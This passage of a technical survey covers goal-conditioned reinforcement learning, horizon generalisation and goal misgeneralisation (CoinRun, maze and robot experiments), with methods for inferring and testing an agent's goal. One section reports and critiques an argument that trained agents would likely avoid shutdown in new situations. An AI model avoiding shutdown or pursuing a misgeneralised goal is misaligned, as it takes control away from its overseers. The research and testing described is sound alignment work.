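OGBench tests combinations with one robot arm that moves blocks and another that solves the puzzle "Lights Out", in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. The recordings contain random moves and presses, while the tests require particular arrangements. GCIQL succeeds 68% of the time with one block, 40% with two, 3% with three and never with four. On the puzzle, its success rate falls from 95% with nine buttons to 26% with sixteen and 12% with twenty-four.

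The high score with nine buttons may not involve any new combinations, because nine buttons have only 512 patterns and the recordings may well contain them all. Twenty-four buttons have about 16.8 million patterns, so even a score of 12% suggests some generalisation. However, the larger tasks also take longer, so it is hard to tell whether new combinations or greater distance causes the failures.

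Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, largely remove this difficulty by asking the arm to move a single block while the others stay put. They tested SAW, an earlier method that trains a policy for distant goals partly by copying a teacher policy that aims for nearby subgoals. SAW moved the block 76% of the time when no other blocks were on the table, but 64%, 18% and 2% of the time with one, two and three others. The task was equally short each time, so distance cannot explain the drop.

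### Distant goals can harm nearby ones

The argument for horizon generalisation assumes an agent that reaches nearby goals well. Zhou and colleagues found that training on distant goals can weaken this ability. They gave each trained agent a series of subgoals from a program with access to the solution, always the same number of steps ahead. The agents had the same tasks and subgoals, but the distance of the relabelled goals used in training varied. The main results are averages over four tasks with blocks and household objects.

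Agents trained by imitation did much worse as their training goals became more distant, even though they only had to reach nearby subgoals in the test. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also did worse, but the drop was smaller and depended on the objective and the type of policy. Replacing some training goals with random, unrelated states made every method worse.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how much information a goal gives about the action that led to it. Suppose recordings show an agent moving three blocks in random order. The state after one move shows which block the agent chose first, giving $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits of information. The final arrangement gives no information about that choice, because all six orders lead to it.

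They measure this with the mutual information $I(A;G\mid S)$, the average amount that the goal reveals about the action when the state is already known. Let $X$ be a later state in a recording and $Y$ a still later one. If the recorded behaviour is Markovian, $Y$ depends on the action only through $X$, so $Y$ reveals nothing about the action that $X$ doesn't. It follows that

$$I(A;X\mid S)-I(A;Y\mid S)=I(A;X\mid S,Y)\ \ge\ 0.$$

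The information therefore never increases with distance. It decreases when different actions lead to different nearby states whose routes later merge. In the fork, the routes never merge, so an agent in $g_1$ must have gone left.

A second result concerns how far a trained policy $\pi$ can differ from past behaviour $\beta$, which ignores the goal:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\beta)^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_Q^2]}{8\alpha^2}+I(A;G\mid S).$$

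TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions. $\Delta_Q$ is the gap between the highest and lowest value among the recorded actions, and a small $\alpha$ makes the policy follow the values more closely. Imitation has no value term, so it depends entirely on the information in the goals. Reinforcement learning can also use differences in value, although these also shrink as the goal gets farther away.

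The theory does not fully explain the experiments. The bound averages over all training goals, so it does not explain why the agent gets worse at nearby ones. This may be partly because the agent practises them less. With geometric relabelling, 65% of training goals lie within ten steps at $\gamma=0.9$, but only 10% at $\gamma=0.99$. Park and colleagues also note that the standard recordings for the robot arm come from non-Markovian scripts, so the inequality need not hold for them.

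Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how much small changes in each input affected the agents' actions. As training goals became more distant, the goal's share of this sensitivity fell and the current state's share rose. This happened at all tested distances between state and goal, and most strongly for imitation. The measure is local and doesn't estimate mutual information, but it suggests that the network had learned to respond less to its goal in general.

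Their remedy, Sobolev bootstrapping, starts from SAW. The teacher only ever trains on nearby subgoals, so it remains sensitive to them. The student already copies the teacher's actions, and now also has to match how those actions change with the state:

$$e^{A}\,\left\lVert\frac{\partial\pi(a\mid s,g)}{\partial s}-\frac{\partial\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s,w)}{\partial s}\right\rVert^2.$$

Here $w$ is the teacher's subgoal, and $A$ estimates how much progress towards $g$ the subgoal represents. The penalty doesn't include sensitivity to the goal, because the two policies receive different goals, but that sensitivity also rose. The table gives success rates in percent over eight training runs.

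| Task | GCIQL | SAW | SAW with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 73 | 87 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 35 | 39 |
| Two blocks | 40 | 40 | 57 |
| Three blocks | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Four blocks | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Puzzle, nine buttons | 95 | 9 | 15 |
| Puzzle, sixteen buttons | 26 | 26 | 41 |

In the tests that required moving one block, the remedy raised success from 18% to 74% with two other blocks present and from 2% to 35% with three others. The recordings therefore contained enough information for the task, but SAW had not used it.

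A general penalty on sensitivity to the state did not have this effect. It left success at 4–5% with three blocks to arrange, so the teacher's example matters. When the teacher and student networks were the same size, the three-block result stayed at 30%, but the result in the giant ant maze fell from 87% to 80%. The remedy was less dependable when added to a related method that generates its own subgoals, where it raised success for the humanoid in the large maze from 21% to 47% but lowered success with a single block from 81% to 59%.

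### Estimation error or lost information

Errors in value estimates cannot explain what happened to the imitating agents, because these agents have no value function and received nearby subgoals throughout the test. Such errors are the more familiar explanation for failure at long range, since they accumulate as TD learning passes value back from a distant goal.

In OGBench, imitation often does better with short recordings than with long ones, although short recordings should make distant goals harder to reach. For the ant in the medium maze, success rises from 29% to 45%, and from 11% to 67% with camera images. Shorter recordings limit hindsight relabelling to nearer goals, from which the agent should learn more about each action. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so this further evidence is only suggestive.

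Other results suggest errors in the estimates. In the giant maze with long recordings, GCIVL and GCIQL never got the point to its goal, while quasimetric RL did so 68% of the time. All three methods used the same recordings, so missing information cannot explain the gap, but they also differ in how they turn values into actions. The small navigation task of Myers and colleagues (2025) is a cleaner comparison because both the recordings and the rule for choosing actions stayed the same. In that task, the shortest-path correction greatly improved the agent's success at long range.

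Which problem dominates probably depends on the task. In a maze with few routes, an agent can still work out which way to turn from a distant goal, but it can infer little from a finished arrangement of blocks about which block was placed first. One comparison by Zhou and colleagues is consistent with this. OTA, a method that shortens the chain of value updates, reached 77% with the ant in the giant maze, compared with 65% for HIQL, but only 2% with two blocks.

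When an agent fails to reach a distant goal, a designer can narrow down the cause by giving it nearby waypoints along a route known to work. If it now succeeds, it can handle the individual steps, and a planner that supplies waypoints may be enough. If it still fails, the designer can train a second agent only on nearby goals and give it the same waypoints. Success would suggest that distant training goals harmed the first agent, so drawing more of its training goals from nearby states should help. If the second agent also fails, the problem lies in the data or in basic control, and better long-range estimates will not fix it.

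## Inferring which goal an agent has learned

An agent can also fail a test by going competently to the wrong place. Waypoints and better value estimates won't help then, because the agent already has the skills the task requires. The designer needs to work out which goal the agent is pursuing, often from its behaviour alone.

### Rewards that training cannot separate

Since $V=MR$, the reward in a state affects a policy's value only if the policy visits that state. If two reward functions agree on every state that any policy can reach in training, each policy therefore has the same value under both, and no training result can distinguish them.

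Suppose the corridor $K$ in the fork stays closed during training, so that action R leaves the agent in $s_0$. One designer gives a reward of 1 in $g_1$, and another gives 1 in $g_1$ and 2 in $g_3$. Neither agent reaches $g_3$, so the same training run produces the same agent for both designers. When the corridor opens, the agent should go left under the first designer's reward but right under the second's, which gives 16.2 for going right and 8.1 for going left, so the agent can satisfy at most one of the designers.

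An observer who sees only behaviour, without the rewards, has even less to go on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) borrows a distinction from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour. Some pairs of rewards, such as a reward and twice that reward, favour the same policies in every situation, so confusing them does no harm. Other pairs favour the same behaviour only in the situations observed so far. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls two goals ambiguous if they have the same optimal policies in every training situation. It proves that if training guarantees only that an agent is capable and behaves optimally in those situations, the agent may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere, though the proof doesn't show how likely this is.

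Behaviour carries some information about states the agent avoids. If the corridor is open and a competent agent still goes to $g_1$, the reward in $g_3$ can't be higher than in $g_1$. This inference holds only if the agent knew it could reach $g_3$.

### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, where the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the episode ended when the agent reached it. "At the coin" and "at the end of the level" therefore described the same states, so each policy's occupancy of one equaled its occupancy of the other.

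Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, a term they take from Rohin Shah. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that it can happen even when the designer has specified the reward correctly. In the coin experiment, the reward was exactly what the designers wanted, and changing it would not have helped.

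Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random levels reduced it further. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

"Go to the end" is ambiguous, because the agents might have learned either to approach the wall or just to keep moving right. To separate these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agents went through it all 114 times they reached it. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates values during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. It also gave almost the same values whether or not a coin was visible. Someone who inferred the goal from the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour, even after ruling out the coin as the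 goal.

Their other tests follow the same pattern, in which a change to the environment pulls two goals apart.

| Goals that coincide in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Coin; end of the level | Coin in a random place | Usually ran to the end |
| End wall; moving right | Permeable wall | Went through every time |
| Cheese; top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
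| Yellow objects; diagonal lines | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Opening chests; collecting keys | More keys than chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

### When exceptions are rare

With the coin moved in 2% of levels, the two goals no longer agree on all reachable states, so enough training should separate them. In practice, this depends on how much return the agent loses by pursuing the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal can do clearly badly at the right one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal can lose at most $\alpha$ on average. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$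 of the best return, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may produce such an agent.

In two of three kinds of maze, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the wrong goal until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore can't be assumed to be enough in other tasks.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner has high regret only on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of those levels. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of levels. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all their regret-based methods trained agents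 to pursue the right goal even when only 1% of levels distinguished the two goals.

The guarantee depends on accurate regret estimates. In the maze with keys and chests, one method used the best return seen so far to estimate the best possible return. This estimate was often too low in the levels that mattered, and the method did worse than ordinary training. A method that only replays levels also can't find distinguishing levels if there are none to replay.

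### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar state the ambiguity formally, in an argument that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes a reward for getting the coin, a reward for reaching the end of the level, and a single reward for reaching the end when the coin is there and standing still when it isn't.

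Krakovna and Kramar use the set of compatible reward functions to argue that a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Suppose the agent can either shut down or go to one of nine other states and stay there, and none of these states can lead back to anything seen in training. Swapping rewards among the new states then turns one compatible reward function into another. If rewards are non-negative and the agent gives enough weight to the future, shutting down is best only when it has the highest reward of the ten. By symmetry, this holds for at most about one in ten compatible reward functions.

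*Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that treating a share of rewards as a probability assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward in the set. CoinRun is evidence against this assumption. Training doesn't constrain rewards in levels where the coin has been moved, so very few of the compatible rewards would send an agent to the end of those levels. Yet the agents went there consistently, across several training runs. So although the set correctly describes which rewards are compatible with optimal training behaviour, it is a poor guide to what a particular agent will do.

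A more basic objection is that a trained network may not represent or optimise any reward at all. Training uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, which may produce a collection of habits, such as moving right and approaching a coin that happens to be close. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents fit this description. When the cheese could lie anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, whereas an agent that had fully optimised its training reward would have followed the cheese.

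An agent's behaviour may be optimal for a reward that its network doesn't store anywhere, just as a thrown ball follows an equation without containing it. But this is a very weak claim, because every behaviour, including pure habit, is optimal for some reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and a reward of 1 for the actions a deterministic policy takes and 0 for all other actions makes that policy uniquely optimal. Attributing a goal to an agent is therefore useful only if the goal is simpler than a list of the agent's actions and predicts what it will do next.

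Langosco and colleagues tested one way of checking this by comparing how well two kinds of explanation predict a path through a grid. In one, the agent heads for some square with occasional random moves, and in the other it reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. For a path to the wrong square, the goal explanation predicted the path much better. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability that the agent had a goal was only 7%. However, the paths were scripted rather than produced by trained agents, and the calculation becomes intractable in large environments.

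### Preferences outside training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines whether trained agents show consistent preferences where training gave them no reason to have any. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal, and others trained on one goal and then a second. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first.

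They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as $\sigma(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))$. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred a cross to a ring, a ring to a diamond and a diamond to a cross. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the rest. This is good evidence that the agents' behaviour has a goal-like structure outside training, whatever the network computes internally.

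One team found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the line. Both teams trained convolutional networks with the same algorithm, so a tester shouldn't assume a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

Earlier goals also persisted. In Brown and Young's model, an object's score is the sum of its features' scores, and training raises the scores of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. When training switches to a red ring, the ring already scores 0.5 for being red, and the missing 0.5 is split equally, so red ends at 0.75 and ring at 0.25. The red ring now scores 1, but the red cross scores 1.25 because cross keeps its 0.5, so the agent would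 prefer its old goal to the one it trained on last.

The full model also learns how salient each feature is and how easily the network confuses features. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences in preferences. All the agents used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, with one training run per training history.

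### Giving the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal explicitly, but how it will interpret that goal in new conditions can still be ambiguous, because its training data may fit more than one interpretation. If the instruction "pick up the cup" always came with a cup on the left of the table, the network may have learned to connect the word "cup" with the object or with the left side.

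The network may also have learned to ignore its goal. If each training scene always comes with the same instruction, the scene determines the right action and the instruction adds no information. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a robot model without instructions. Over 24 tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. A high success rate on familiar scenes is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

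Tests with changed instructions are more revealing. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the robot models still handled the original object in nearly all runs. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a model carried out its usual task when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, and closed its gripper on empty air when the object was missing.

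*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) comes closest to CoinRun. It tested six robot models with objects moved from their training locations, and found that the arm often went to where the named object had been in training. In several models, attention to the object's name also did not follow the object to its new location. In π0.5, which was compared with *PRTS* earlier, attention did follow the object, so the model had the information it needed to find its goal, but the arm still usually went to the old location.

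These failures call for different data. To learn to use its goal, an agent needs recordings that show several goals from the same scene. Hindsight relabelling can provide these if the recorded futures differ. To learn that a name refers to an object and not a place, the agent needs recordings with the object in different places, which relabelling alone cannot supply.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment in which the input could specify some goals and not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and it was often impossible to explain their choice. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment may act as a hidden goal input. For example, an agent might go for the coin in levels with one layout and for the wall in levels with another. In that case there is no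 single answer to what the agent's goal is, and testing it in one layout tells us little about what it will pursue in another.

### Inferring a goal from occupancy

Occupancy models give a way to compare candidate goals. Let $\pi_g$ be the policy we expect from an agent pursuing $g$, and suppose we see the agent in state $x$ at a random time $\tau$, drawn as before. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(g\mid x)\ \propto\ \Pr(g)\,p^{\pi_g}(x\mid s_0).$$

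A goal scores well if an agent pursuing it would often visit the state where we observed the agent. Suppose an agent in the fork takes the wrong first turn 10% of the time, and we see it at $J$. The occupancy of $J$ is 0.081 for an agent pursuing $g_1$ or $g_2$ and 0.009 for one pursuing $g_3$. If the three goals were equally likely before this observation, their probabilities are now 47%, 47% and 5%. We can't distinguish $g_1$ from $g_2$ using anything the agent did before reaching $J$.

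With a complete demonstration, one can use the actions as well. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, assume that the demonstrator prefers trajectories with more goal reward but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The probability of a goal after a trajectory is then proportional to

$$\Pr(g)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)-\log Z_g\Big).$$

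$Z_g$ is the average, over the trajectories of an agent with no goal, of the exponential of the total reward for $g$. It is large for goals that are easy to reach, so reaching one of them counts as weaker evidence of intent. Without this correction, a doorway that everyone walks through would look like a popular destination.

$Z_g$ is hard to calculate, so the paper's method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), learns the probabilities from practice. The agent repeatedly picks a rarely visited state as its goal and tries to reach it, which trains a contrastive critic and a goal-conditioned policy. Because the agent knows each attempt's goal, it can also train another network to predict the goal from the trajectory. It can then infer a demonstrator's goal from a single demonstration and pursue it without further training.

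Wantlin and colleagues prove that this training objective leads to the correct probabilities if the demonstrator pursues a single goal and behaves like the agent's own fully trained policy. A clumsy demonstrator, or one with a different idea of the best route, could lead the agent to infer the wrong goal.

The guessing network treats each state and action in the demonstration as separate evidence, turning each into a Gaussian distribution over goals and multiplying these together. In every environment tested, this did better than a network that processed the whole trajectory at once. But a product of Gaussians has only one peak. After a demonstration that stops at $J$, where the correct answer is "$g_1$ or $g_2$", that peak would tend to lie between the two.

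In tests with a simulated two-jointed arm, a pushing task and a four-legged ant, CIRL earned a larger share of the demonstrator's reward than FB, HILP, or copying the action from the most similar state in the demonstration. FB did worse than CIRL even when it trained on the demonstrator's own data. Much of CIRL's advantage seems to come from better control, because it also did better when both methods took the last state of the demonstration as the goal. Giving FB the goal that CIRL inferred improved FB's results, but they were still worse than CIRL's.

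The demonstrators in these tests were contrastive RL agents pursuing single goals, which is almost exactly what CIRL assumes. Wantlin and colleagues also tried three tasks that instead rewarded the ant for running, jumping or flipping. After they added height and velocities to the description of a goal, CIRL again came closer to the demonstrator's reward than FB and HILP did. All of these results come from one training seed, so small differences are weak evidence.

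### When inference fails

Taking the most visited state as the goal can go wrong even with unlimited data. Wantlin and colleagues prove this with two states. In $s_1$, the demonstrator can stay or try to leave, and each attempt to leave succeeds half the time. Success takes it to $s_2$, where it remains. A demonstrator that wants to be in $s_2$ tries to leave at every step, and its occupancy of $s_1$ is

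$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2}.$$

At $\gamma=0.5$ this is 0.67, so the demonstrator spends two thirds of its discounted time in $s_1$, the state it is trying to leave. FB imitates by averaging $B$ over the demonstrated states, which in effect rewards states for being visited. If both states are equally common in its training data, FB therefore assigns $s_1$ a higher reward and stays there. This happens whenever $\gamma$ is below 2/3. At $\gamma=0.9$ the occupancy of $s_1$ is only 0.18, and FB identifies the right goal. Comparing goals avoids the mistake at any discount, because a competent agent whose goal was $s_1$ would never have tried to leave.

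A mixed reward may not correspond to any single goal. With rewards of 1 in $g_1$ and 0.6 in $g_3$, an agent at the fork goes to $g_1$, so an observer will infer the goal $g_1$. That goal predicts the agent's behaviour correctly only under the conditions of the demonstration. If someone blocks the way to $g_1$, the agent goes right, while an agent whose only goal is $g_1$ would have no reason to prefer either direction.

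Even then, some behaviour fits no single goal. A courier who shuttles between two depots spends half the time at each, while an agent pursuing either depot would go there and stay. Neither depot explains the courier's behaviour well, but the probabilities of the candidate goals still add up to 1, so the method may assign one depot a high probability. Including an explanation without a goal, as Langosco and colleagues did for paths in a grid, makes such cases detectable. A similar problem arises when a task ends in a different state from the one that matters. An ant that has just jumped is back on the ground, so taking the last state as the goal would teach another ant to stand still.

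### Testing between rival goals

Observation alone is often inconclusive, but a tester can choose the situations in which to observe.

1. **List the rivals.** For each feature of the goal, write down what else was always true when the agent succeeded in training. Position, direction, colour and shape are obvious candidates. Others are useful intermediate steps, such as collecting keys, and the place where a named object usually stood. For an agent with several training stages, include the goals of the earlier ones.

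2. **Find where they disagree.** For the intended reward $R$ and a rival $R'$, compute an optimal policy for each and look for starting states $s$ with a large gap
$$V_R^{\pi_R}(s)-V_R^{\pi_{R'}}(s).$$
In the fork with the corridor closed, the gap between the two designers' rewards is zero everywhere. With the corridor open, it is 8.1 at $s_0$ for the designer who wants $g_1$. An FB model can suggest candidates quickly, but its blind spots may hide a difference, so it is worth checking the chosen states by hand.

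3. **Make the test easy.** The agent should be able to reach either goal with skills it has already shown. Add control trials in the same new surroundings in which the goals still coincide. An agent that fails these too may simply lack the competence, which calls for the tests of distance and recombination described earlier.

4. **Record every outcome.** Note whether the agent reached the intended goal, the rival or neither, and compare the results with those of an agent that ignores the goal. In CoinRun, some agents will touch the coin by accident on their way to the wall.

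5. **Vary what shouldn't matter.** Change the layout, the background and the starting position, since any of these may act as a hidden goal input. If an agent passes 300 independent trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in situations like those tested.

6. **Train on some of the disagreements and keep the rest for testing.** If the agent pursues the rival, add distinguishing situations to its training, and increase their share until it passes on the ones held back. Then go through the list again, because the agent may have moved on to another rival, such as a goal that fits all the new training situations as well.

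Two goals may agree in every state the agent can reach. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the environment, as Langosco and colleagues did when they let the agent walk through the wall.
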